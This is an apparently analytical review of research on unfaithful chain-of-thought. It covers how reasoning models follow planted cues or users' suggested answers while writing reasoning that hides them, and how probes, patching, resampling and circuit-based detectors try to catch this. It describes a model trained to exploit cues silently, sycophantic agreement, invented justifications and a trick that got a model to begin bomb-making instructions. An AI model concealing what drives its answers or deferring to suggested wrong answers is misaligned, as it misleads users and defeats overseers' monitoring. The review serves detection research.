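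Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The team also had a clear guess about the cosine case before they started, but an auditor looking for an unknown cue would not have one. They leave open whether unfaithful traces share a signature that an automatic classifier could learn.

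The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. This is a large gap for work on cues, and another of the team's experiments suggests how much it can matter. The team tricked the model into starting to explain how to make a bomb, then suppressed the features that mark a new sentence. The model refused outright when they held attention fixed, but kept complying when they let attention change.

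Transcoders may also simplify the computation too much. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose workings are known exactly. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. In the cosine case, the same kind of replacement could have linked the user's 4 directly to the digit 8 and hidden the division. The division did appear in that graph, but a step missing from another graph would be weak evidence that the model skipped it.

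### A model trained to exploit cues silently

A model known to use cues without mentioning them would help. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar made one by training Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Their model answers 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a cue and 38% without one. It never mentions the cue and writes plausible reasoning instead.

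They used transcoders made for the original model rather than training new ones. These are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released for the whole Gemma 3 family. Where the transcoders fail to reproduce the retrained model's activations, the retraining has presumably added new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, were active in the retrained model on every prompt tested but never in the original model.

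The pattern of failures was nearly the same whether the cue pointed to the right answer or a wrong one (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has learned a way of concealing cues whatever their content. I would be more cautious, because they report that the cue-specific signal was about ten times smaller than the total change from training. If most of that change is in format, the two conditions would correlate strongly even without a concealment mechanism. They accept that the transcoders can't separate reading the cue from harmless changes of format.

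That limits the method's usefulness to an auditor, who needs to know in which runs the cue mattered. A feature that is active on every prompt can identify the retrained model but can't single out those runs.

### Cue words inside silent traces

Zaman and Srivastava looked for the cue inside ordinary models with the logit lens, a way of reading a network's intermediate results as words. The lens applies the model's final conversion early, using its matrix U to turn activations into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. They used it on z, the output of a layer's attention:

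logits = U · LayerNorm(z)

They took traces without cue words such as "Stanford" or "professor" and found every position where a cue word ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens at any layer. Cue words often appeared near the word "answer" and at contrast words such as "however". Cue words also appeared at phrases that refer back, such as "given these", and at the numbers that open a new step. In Llama-3.2-3B, under the professor cue, the cue words' scores peaked twice between layers 20 and 25.

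Zaman and Srivastava find the step numbers the most intriguing, since they may mean that the cue shapes how the model organises its explanation. But attention may copy "professor" from the prompt without the word affecting anything the model writes next, and they acknowledge that the lens doesn't show a causal effect. One could test for an effect by removing the professor's signal at "however" and checking whether the rest of the sentence changed. Cue words would also turn up at these positions fairly often by chance, because most traces are full of step numbers and contrast words.

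### Copying activations between paired prompts

The lens can also miss a cue that does affect the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The researchers took science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then ran the prompt with the opinion, but replaced the last token's residual stream at one layer with the one from the prompt without the opinion.

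If Δ is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the cued answer, the share of the original preference that a patch at layer l restores is:

recovery(l) = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_cued) / (Δ_plain − Δ_cued)

Suppose Δ on the planets question is 3 in favour of Venus without the professor's remark and −2 with it. A patch that raises Δ from −2 to −0.5 has a recovery of 1.5 / 5, or 0.3.

A patch might restore the answer only because it carries the answer, so Chen and colleagues added a control. In a third prompt, they stated no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter. Patching into this prompt shows where the model retrieves an answer, whatever the reason for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery in the control stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. With the opinion in the prompt, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion was already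 affecting the outcome at that depth, but the logit lens detected no preference between the options.

They then patched individual attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between token positions. Heads in the later layers mattered in both comparisons. A few early heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and their outputs encoded the user's choice but not the correct answer. Disabling a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

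Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer, so a detector built on the first set could miss this kind of pressure.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses patching both to suppress sycophancy when a prompt contains an opinion and to induce it when the prompt doesn't. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patches heads one by one for sycophancy and for lying. The heads that mattered for one tended to matter for the other, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93 in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters and above, patching every head took more computing power than the researchers had.

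Chen and colleagues had the model answer immediately, after the words "I believe the answer is (". With a reasoning model, thousands of tokens may separate the cue from the answer, and the cued and uncued runs soon contain different text, so there is no obvious position to copy activations from.

### Following a suggestion through a whole trace

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running the same trace after the prompt with the cue and after the prompt without it, then comparing the model's next-token probabilities at every position. Any difference in these probabilities comes from the cue, even where the sampled words happen to be the same.

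They used accounts of ethical dilemmas and added a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. Accuracy against community verdicts fell from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A keyword-assisted search of 500 responses per model found that at least 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the suggestion.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small module to edit the residual stream halfway through the network under one prompt, so that the next-token probabilities would match those under the other. For DeepSeek, the module closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, leaving about half of the suggestion's effect unexplained. A version trained to reproduce the activations themselves closed only 20.4%, and for Gemma it widened the gap.

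They then estimated how much each edit contributed and checked the estimates by removing edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between the estimates and the effects of removal was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of an edit correlated less strongly with its effect, at 0.36 and 0.53.

Many of the most important edits were at tokens with little meaning. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents ranked in the top 5% of positions. Line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question also ranked high, whereas words such as "Analyze" did not. This finding is about the module, so Im and colleagues tested it in the original models by patching activations at the question and filler tokens. They conclude that these tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. In one example, patching out the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine",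 rather than "choose", whether the author was in the wrong.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* also points to tokens of this kind. Models store their belief in each option partly at the delimiter that follows it, and steering the activations there makes the models write a reasoning trace supporting a different option.

So when an experimenter adds the cue but keeps the old trace, part of the cue's direct effect may pass through the activations at the trace's indents and line breaks, where neither a human reader nor a trace monitor could detect it.

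### Blocking attention to the cue

A simpler experiment would stop the model from attending to the cue. A softmax turns attention scores into weights, so setting the score between two positions to −∞ makes its weight zero and stops one from attending to the other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* masks parts of the input this way, but nobody seems to have published a test that blocks only a cue's words in a reasoning model.

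*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, cuts the links from the answer position to the question at every layer, yet the question still influences the answer. In the early layers, the tokens between the question and the answer position absorb the question's content, and the answer position then gets it from them. The experiment therefore measures only what direct access to the question adds.

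A long trace offers thousands of such relays, and Im and colleagues' indents may be among them. Blocking the cue only at the answer would miss any information about it that the trace's tokens already carried. Blocking it at every position from the start would remove its influence entirely, much like deleting it from the prompt. The informative experiments block the cue at only some positions in the trace, such as from one sentence onwards or only at filler tokens.

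### Detectors built on circuits

Tracing examples by hand doesn't scale, so some researchers train classifiers on attribution graphs. The first such method, CRV, comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). It builds a graph for each step of a reasoning trace, summarises the graph's structure as a list of numbers, and trains a classifier on these to predict whether the step is correct.

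*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to detect unfaithful traces. Its detector, CIE-Scorer, selects a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small graph from these tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers. It produces a second list by averaging the model's activations over the sentence. The detector then links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of list, and measures the mismatch between them, treating a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness.

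The table gives the accuracy on traces from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with CRV and with BiGGen, a language-model judge that follows a scoring guide:

| Question set | CIE-Scorer | CRV | BiGGen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (deduction) | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

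A second set of results in the paper gives CIE-Scorer's AQuA accuracy for HLE-Bio and vice versa. The comparison may also be uneven, because the methods may have been tested on different numbers of traces. The circuit methods' accuracies are all whole percentages, as they would be on 100 traces, while the other methods' TruthfulQA scores fit a set of 90. With about 100 traces, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so the lead on AQuA could be due to chance.

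Selecting tokens roughly halved peak memory compared with CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the sets even with an 80-gigabyte processor. Detectors trained on one set often worked on another, but they mostly transferred poorly to or from the algebra problems.

The labels are the main problem for work on cues. Human annotators marked traces as unfaithful if they seemed to contain post-hoc reasoning or steps that didn't support the answer. Nobody added or removed a cue to see whether the answer changed. A trace that never mentions the cue but gives a seemingly sound argument for Mercury could therefore be labeled faithful, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to label it that way too.

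## Is the answer settled before the trace is written?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a cosine to match the user's answer, it was working backwards from that answer. But the traces that Macar and colleagues transplanted, which didn't mention the cue, seemed to move gradually towards the professor's answer. Researchers explain these cases in two ways. If the model commits to the cued answer as soon as it has read the prompt, the trace justifies a choice already made, and researchers can look for the cue's influence in the activations before the first word. If the cue biases many small choices, the answer forms as the model writes, and resampling is the better way to detect the influence.

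### What each account predicts

The 100 cued runs on the planets question all start from the same prompt, so the network computes the same activations in every run until it draws the first word of the trace. A probe at that point would give every run the same score and couldn't pick out the 54 that will end on Mercury. Because an early probe can detect only differences between prompts, it can be nearly perfect only if each prompt leads to the cued answer almost always or almost never, as we would expect if the model commits to an answer before writing the trace.

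If the answer forms during the writing, the early activations can still encode the odds. Suppose the chance of a flip, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, and a probe reads it perfectly. Among flipped runs, q has density 2q, and the share of other runs with a lower value than q is 2q − q². The AUC is then

∫₀¹ 2q(2q − q²) dq = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Mirtaheri and Belkin predicted flips before the trace was written with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, so their probes could have detected only a disposition to flip. Their greedy decoding gives each prompt a single outcome, but that outcome may still depend on a choice between nearly equal options halfway through the trace, which an early probe cannot predict.

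The accounts also differ on what happens when an experimenter cuts or moves the trace:

| Measurement | If the model commits on reading the prompt | If the cue biases many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before the trace | Can predict the answer almost perfectly | Can predict only the odds |
| Forcing an answer before the trace | Usually gives the eventual answer | Often gives a different answer |
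| Resampling with the cue still in the prompt | Cued answer near 0% or 100% from the start | Often starts in between and moves during the trace |
| Transplanting the trace into the uncued prompt | Climbs if the justification is persuasive, or jumps at the stated conclusion | Climbs gradually |
| Steps that change the answer | Almost none | Many, each with a small effect |

The transplant curve separates the accounts poorly, because a trace written to justify Mercury also contains arguments for Mercury. The steady climb that Macar and colleagues found rules out only a commitment that doesn't affect the trace until the last line. Resampling with the professor's remark still in the prompt is more informative. Under gradual bias, the probability of answering Mercury has to climb from 54% to 100% over a trace that ends on Mercury. If it climbs in ten equal steps, each step is 4.6 percentage points,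 so a study that counts only large changes would find none under either account. The curve's starting level therefore matters as much as the number of steps.

### Counting the steps that change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace affects its outcome. They resampled 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and call the difference the step's advantage:

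A(step) = P(same answer | trace including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

With 50 continuations on each side, a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. Du and colleagues therefore pool neighbouring steps where the rate stays level and look for places where it shifts. They call a step consequential if the shift is very probably larger than 10 points and they can attribute it to that step alone. When they split the continuations in half and repeated the analysis, 97 to 99% of the consequential steps in one half were also consequential in the other.

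Du and colleagues mainly asked whether a reader can find these steps from the text. In one geometry problem, two steps both proposed looking for a mistake. One left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. The researchers had language models rate the importance of steps in maths traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, where about 2% of steps were consequential. They scored these judges by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing scores about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measured labels are noisy. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those that ended in a right one. Reading a trace is therefore an unreliable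 way to find out where the model settled on its answer.

The experiment on cues used Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, and 100 personal disputes from an online forum. In each, the forum's users had clearly judged the post's author to be in the wrong. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong. With one response per prompt, the model sided with the author on 37 disputes without the cue and 95 with it. That makes 58 flipped runs, 37 agreeing runs and 5 resisting runs.

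At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of the responses without the cue and 15% of those with it. Consequential steps fell from 5.0% to 1.4% of all steps, and the fall was similar in flipped and agreeing runs. The cue therefore affected the reasoning in the agreeing runs even though the answer stayed the same. The five resisting runs had about as many consequential steps with the cue as without it. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may have ignored the expert throughout those runs, but five runs are too few to rely on.

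In one cued trace, the chance of the cued answer was close to 100% from the first step. Near the end, the model cited the expert and added "So the answer would be B." This made no difference by then, though a reader might think it was the point where the expert's opinion decided the answer. The trace isn't silent, since it mentions the expert, and Du and colleagues don't report silent traces separately.

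The strength of the cue partly explains why these results look like early commitment. If 95% of cued runs end on the cued answer, the probability of that answer must already average about 95% before the first word of the trace, so on most prompts no step can raise it by more than a few points. A weaker cue would leave more room for the trace to affect the answer.

The count could also miss a gradual climb. In simulations, a climb spread over ten steps still produced a consequential label 67% of the time, though the climb was wrongly attributed to a single step. Shifts of only 5 points almost never produced the label. The low count under the cue is therefore evidence against large climbs, whether sudden or gradual, but little evidence against small ones.

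An outcome can be almost certain from the start without being decided at the start. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives a majority of heads in about 98% of runs of 101 tosses, although no single toss matters much and the result isn't decided in advance. A cue that slightly biased every step of a long trace toward the cued answer could make that answer just as predictable. To distinguish this from an early commitment, an experimenter has to find out what the model would answer if it had to answer before reasoning.

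### Stopping the trace early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. The first used probes trained on activations, the second cut the trace and forced the model to choose a letter at once, and the third had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. They tested all three on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, and none of the prompts contained a cue.

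The probes were attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activations when combining them. Goodfire's company summary of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, reports that the best of these averaged 88% accuracy over all positions in MMLU traces. Linear probes on a single token never exceeded 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A weak result from a simple probe partway through a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't yet formed an answer.

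On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could name the answer. Gemini lagged partly because its instructions allowed it to decline until the text indicated a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained even on hard questions.

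In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. One such trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", included a remark about needing to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer for Python 2, then switched at about the point where Python 3 came up in the trace. Traces with high confidence throughout had 0.020 signs of reconsideration per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

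The rest of a trace rarely matters once the probe's confidence is high. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces at 95% probe confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

Smaller models settled on an answer later. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy on MMLU stayed flat for much of the trace and rose towards the end. Macar and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter version for their transplants, also with MMLU questions, so it is more plausible that their traces helped to form the answer. However, a professor's opinion in the prompt might make the same model settle sooner.

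Forced answers can understate how much a model has worked out. In the smaller versions, forced answers hardly improved along the trace, even as the probes did. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the inserted request for an answer may be off-policy. A forced answer also misses anything the model has yet to work out, as in Bogdan and colleagues' example of converting to decimal.

### Changing the answer before the trace

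An answer that a probe can decode before the trace might not affect what the model then writes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this by steering five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. None was a reasoning model. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism.

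Their probe is the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers, w = μ_yes − μ_no, taken at the last token before the trace. They also tested how much the answers depended on the trace, by replacing it either with three dots or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models:

| Task | Probe AUC before the trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
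|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the models nearly always had an answer before writing the trace, but they abandoned it more than half the time when the trace pointed to a different one. So even if the professor's remark makes a model favour Mercury at once, the trace can still confirm or change that choice.

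The probes did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers in the trace. But replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of those answers, so the models may have computed some of them without the trace, in a form that the probes missed.

Cox and colleagues steered models by adding αw to their activations at every token after the prompt, where α sets the strength and direction. This flipped more answers than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. When they steered one model towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, it wrote that he is a basketball player and used this to justify the steered answer. A silent trace that supports the professor's choice with invented facts could arise in the same way.

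Such neat justifications were a minority, however. GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It labelled 47 as having a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults. The size of the last group suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning in general. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, which may have caused some of the flips without any early belief being involved.

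In GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, early probes were weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had almost no effect on its answers, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on their traces and less on any early answer. But failed steering doesn't show that the early answer had no effect. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which tracks how well probes predict whether an answer will be correct, notes that a direction recovered by a probe may be involved in the reasoning and still be a poor one to steer along.

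### Commitment in the first few sentences

Duszenko applied probes and resampling to traces influenced by a cue. In his prompts, a user chatted for several turns, often revealing a personal stake, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. He kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without this pressure. For 509 traces from an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, he sampled 20 continuations from each sentence boundary. The model gave a wrong final answer in 101 of these traces.

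He calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if the chance of a correct answer is at least 50 percentage points lower after it than before it. In one example, the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries and said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, for four sentences. In the fifth, it mentioned the destroyed village and switched to favouring tidal waves, and the log-odds of the correct answer against the suggested one fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

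Anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way into a trace. Across four reasoning models, linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68% at the last token of the prompt (chance is 50%) and 73 to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up gradually and that the prompt doesn't determine it.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is modest, because an accuracy of 68% is well above chance and a more flexible probe might do better. By "gradually" he means over the 30 tokens before an anchor, which is one or two sentences. A 50-point drop at one sentence is also a sudden change, unlike the many small shifts that Macar and colleagues describe. His results fit a model that often commits to an answer soon after it starts writing.

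The number of anchors is hard to explain, though. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but only 87% of the sycophantic traces and 13% of the correct ones are reported to contain an anchor of this size. That is about 141 traces, with an average of more than ten anchors each. The chance of a correct answer would have to fall by 50 percentage points repeatedly within a trace, recovering in between. Perhaps the count used a lower threshold than stated.

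Many of these traces also mentioned the user's suggestion. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that committed the model to the right answer. A model that discusses the suggestion may commit to an answer in that sentence, while a trace that never mentions it may have no sentence where the model commits.

### Where each account fits

Early commitment is most plausible when the model can answer easily. Large models usually have the answer to a recall question before they write anything, and a strong cue can have a similar effect on a harder question by supplying an answer that the model can adopt. Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts when the prompt included the expert's opinion are consistent with early commitment, but many small biases could have made them just as predictable.

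In maths, where the same model had no cue, it rarely started out committed to a wrong answer: Du and colleagues found that continuations favoured the eventual wrong answer throughout in only 12.4% of its wrong responses. In 59% the answer became more likely without any single step accounting for half the rise, and in 24% one step did. The trace has more influence on the answer when questions are hard, reasoning models are smaller or cues are moderate. The medical answers that Bürger and colleagues studied are the clearest example, since the models almost never gave them without a trace.

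Differences between the experiments could explain much of the apparent conflict. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models were smaller than the one Macar and colleagues used, and most were not reasoning models. Macar and colleagues also accepted any cue effect above 10 points, so the answers to many of their questions may not have been settled when the trace began.

Only Duszenko appears to have used both early probes and resampling on the same cued runs, and he did not restrict the comparison to silent traces. A better test would start with prompts on which nearly every cued run follows the cue silently. The experimenter would force an answer before the first word of the trace, with and without the cue, and again after each sentence. If the cued answer appears at once, the model probably committed to it while reading the prompt. If it becomes common only as the trace goes on, the cue made the outcome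 predictable without settling it in advance.

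## Do the detectors pick up cue influence or something that goes with it?

A probe trained on flipped and agreeing runs learns to predict a label based on comparing two answers, and that label can be wrong for a particular run. Even when the label is right, the probe could be detecting something that tends to accompany flips, such as a hard question or a wrong answer, instead of the cue's influence.

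### Labels from a single pair of runs

Suppose a weaker cue on the planets question raises the rate of Mercury answers from 12% to 38%, a cue effect of 26 percentage points. If the cue never pushes a run away from Mercury, Bürger and colleagues' formula gives the share of Mercury answers that the cue caused as (0.38 − 0.12) / 0.38, or 68%.

When a cued run and an uncued run are sampled independently, only the cued run ends on Mercury in 0.38 × 0.88 = 33% of pairs. These pairs count as flipped, although the cue changes the answer in only 26% of runs. Even if neither run had the cue, 0.12 × 0.88 = 11% of pairs would count as flipped.

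Whether a cued Mercury run counts as flipped or agreeing depends on the uncued run it is paired with, so 88% of the cued runs count as flipped, whatever their traces contain. On this question, no detector that uses only the cued run can separate flipped from agreeing runs better than chance. Across questions, such a detector can do better by identifying those on which the model seldom gives the cued answer without the cue. If the model always follows the cue, and the rate at which it gives the cued answer without the cue is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible AUC is 0.83, which a detector can reach using that rate alone.

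Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi measured this kind of noise in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, which also bases its labels on one uncued and one cued answer per problem. In 185 traces from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one that the user suggested, without mentioning the suggestion. But when Llama tried the same problems once more without a cue, it solved 59% of them. Only 25% of Llama's problems and 29% of Qwen's went unsolved in two further attempts.

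These figures limit how many of the switches the suggestion could have caused. If b and c are the rates of the right answer without and with the suggestion, the share of right answers caused by the suggestion is (c − b) / c, which can't exceed 1 − b. With b averaging 0.59, the suggestion caused the answer in at most about 41% of Llama's "flipped" traces, again assuming that it never moved a run away from the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues say that their label describes the sampled trace, not what the model can solve.

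### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding, which Mirtaheri and Belkin used, removes this noise, but a single outcome per prompt is a poor estimate of a rate. Under the weaker cue, Venus would probably still be the most common answer to the planets question, so the greedy run would probably end on Venus with or without the cue. The experimenter would record a resisting run and miss the 26-point effect. On another question, a shift from 49% to 51% might flip the greedy answer and get the same label as a shift from 2% to 98%.

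Greedy decoding also doesn't separate the effect of a cue's content from the effect of adding any sentence. If two answers are nearly tied, filler text could switch the model from one to the other. A better label would be the share of runs in which the answer is due to the cue, estimated from many runs with and without it after subtracting the effect of filler text. That takes hundreds of runs per question, which is why most studies use only one run with the cue and one without.

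### Difficulty, confidence and the wording of the cue

Guo and colleagues' log-odds measurements imply that a cue changes more answers when the model is undecided. A probe that detects the model's confidence or the question's difficulty could therefore predict which answers change without detecting any reaction to the cue.

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* raises the possibility that the OLMo probe, which reached an AUC of 0.85 before the trace, was detecting question difficulty rather than cue influence. It proposes training a new probe on activations from the uncued prompt and testing how well that probe predicts which answers the cue will change. Those activations can't encode a reaction to the cue because the prompt doesn't contain it. If the new probe does as well as the old one, the old one was probably detecting difficulty.

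Angdembay and colleagues ran a similar control. Their probes separated traces with a silent switch from traces of problems that the model had solved unaided. With the finished trace as input, the AUC was 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. Probes given only the question reached 0.646 and 0.664, and a text classifier reached 0.611 and 0.751. The finished-trace probes therefore beat the better baseline by only 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Difficulty is a particular concern because the silent-switch traces come from problems the model missed, while the others come from problems it solved.

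A probe can also respond to the wording of the cue rather than its influence. The OLMo write-up reports an AUC of 0.945 at the end of the trace for a probe trained on six kinds of cue together, but an average of 0.845 for probes trained and tested on one kind. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. But a probe trained on all six can also score higher by recognising which cue is in the prompt, because some cues change far more answers than others. In the write-up, the claim of unauthorised access to the answer key accounted for 86 of 174 changed answers.

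Some probes also worked on cues they had not been trained on, so wording isn't the whole explanation. Four of the cues have little wording in common: the professor, the model's supposed earlier answer, the answer-key tag and the automated grader. Probes trained on one of these and tested on another generally had an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9. Probes trained on reordered options, however, scored only 0.28 to 0.65 on the other cues. So a probe trained on authority-like cues may miss influence of a different kind.

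### When the answer is wrong

Misleading cues produce wrong answers, so a detector may pick up the errors rather than the cues' influence. Angdembay and colleagues tested how well answer correctness alone predicts human judgements of faithfulness. They used FaithCoT-Bench, in which human annotators marked traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Its prompts contain no planted cues, and it covers the four question sets on which Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer.

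Just over two thirds of the unfaithful traces ended on a wrong answer, and nearly three quarters of the faithful ones ended on a right answer. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is the average of those two shares, so labeling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong gives an AUC of about 0.70. This rule can't serve as a detector because it requires the answer key, but a detector that scores below 0.70 may have learned only to guess roughly whether the answer is wrong.

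The table compares the AUCs of several signals on the 633 traces for which all of them were available:

| Signal | All traces | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 by definition | 0.5 by definition |
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
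| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |

Only the judge did better than wrongness alone, with an AUC of 0.782 compared with 0.703 on all 1,303 labelled traces. On wrong answers, none of the automatic scores reliably separated unfaithful errors from honest ones. The judge did, though much less well than on right answers. Its scores also predicted whether an answer was wrong, with an AUC of 0.684.

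The step-removal score works backwards. For a trace of T steps that ends on answer a, it deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = (1/T) Σ | P(a | full trace) − P(a | trace without step i) |

Unfaithful traces tended to score higher than faithful ones, although a high score is supposed to show that the answer depends on the stated steps and that the trace is therefore faithful. Among traces with right answers, the average was 0.405 for unfaithful ones and 0.230 for faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem works out the deleted step again, so its answer hardly changes, while a model that can't solve it depends on the text that leads to the answer. Macar and colleagues had to repeat their deletions for a similar reason.

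The score was also reversed on the silent switches caused by the user's suggestion, with AUCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because the comparison traces came from problems the model had solved unaided, where deleting a step should matter little.

The annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have affected their judgements. The labels have also changed between versions. In the released data, 69% of unfaithful traces have wrong answers, but the benchmark's paper implies 52%. Until July 2026, the documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have attributed each result to the opposite group.

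### Testing cue-trained probes on human labels

If a probe trained on cues detects only features of that experiment, it should fail on traces that humans marked as unfaithful for other reasons. Angdembay and colleagues first checked whether probes could learn the human labels directly. On wrong answers, a Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.67 on held-out traces, while Qwen's 0.55 was indistinguishable from chance. On right answers, Qwen's probe reached 0.70, but Llama's result was inconclusive because only 26 of its traces were unfaithful. Probes trained on wrong answers didn't work on right ones, and vice versa, so a single direction for unfaithfulness seems unlikely.

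They then trained probes on two kinds of manufactured rationalisation. For the first, they told a model the right answer to a maths problem and asked for a convincing derivation. They compared these derivations with ones the model had found unaided, and removed the instruction before reading the activations. Probes distinguished the two in all seven models tested, with AUCs of up to 0.81. But on the human labels, the Llama probe's AUC averaged 0.431 across layers for wrong answers and 0.557 for right ones, neither significantly above chance. These results suggest that instructed rationalisations make poor training data, even though they are easy to produce and detect.

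The second kind was silent switches after a user's suggestion. The Llama probe trained on maths problems averaged 0.616 on human-labelled wrong answers (p = 0.017), but its 0.555 on right answers was not significant. On the same wrong answers, a probe trained only on the questions scored 0.413 and a text classifier scored 0.476, so difficulty and wording are unlikely explanations. Qwen's maths probe didn't transfer at all. When the probes were trained on logic questions instead, Qwen's transferred weakly and Llama's did not.

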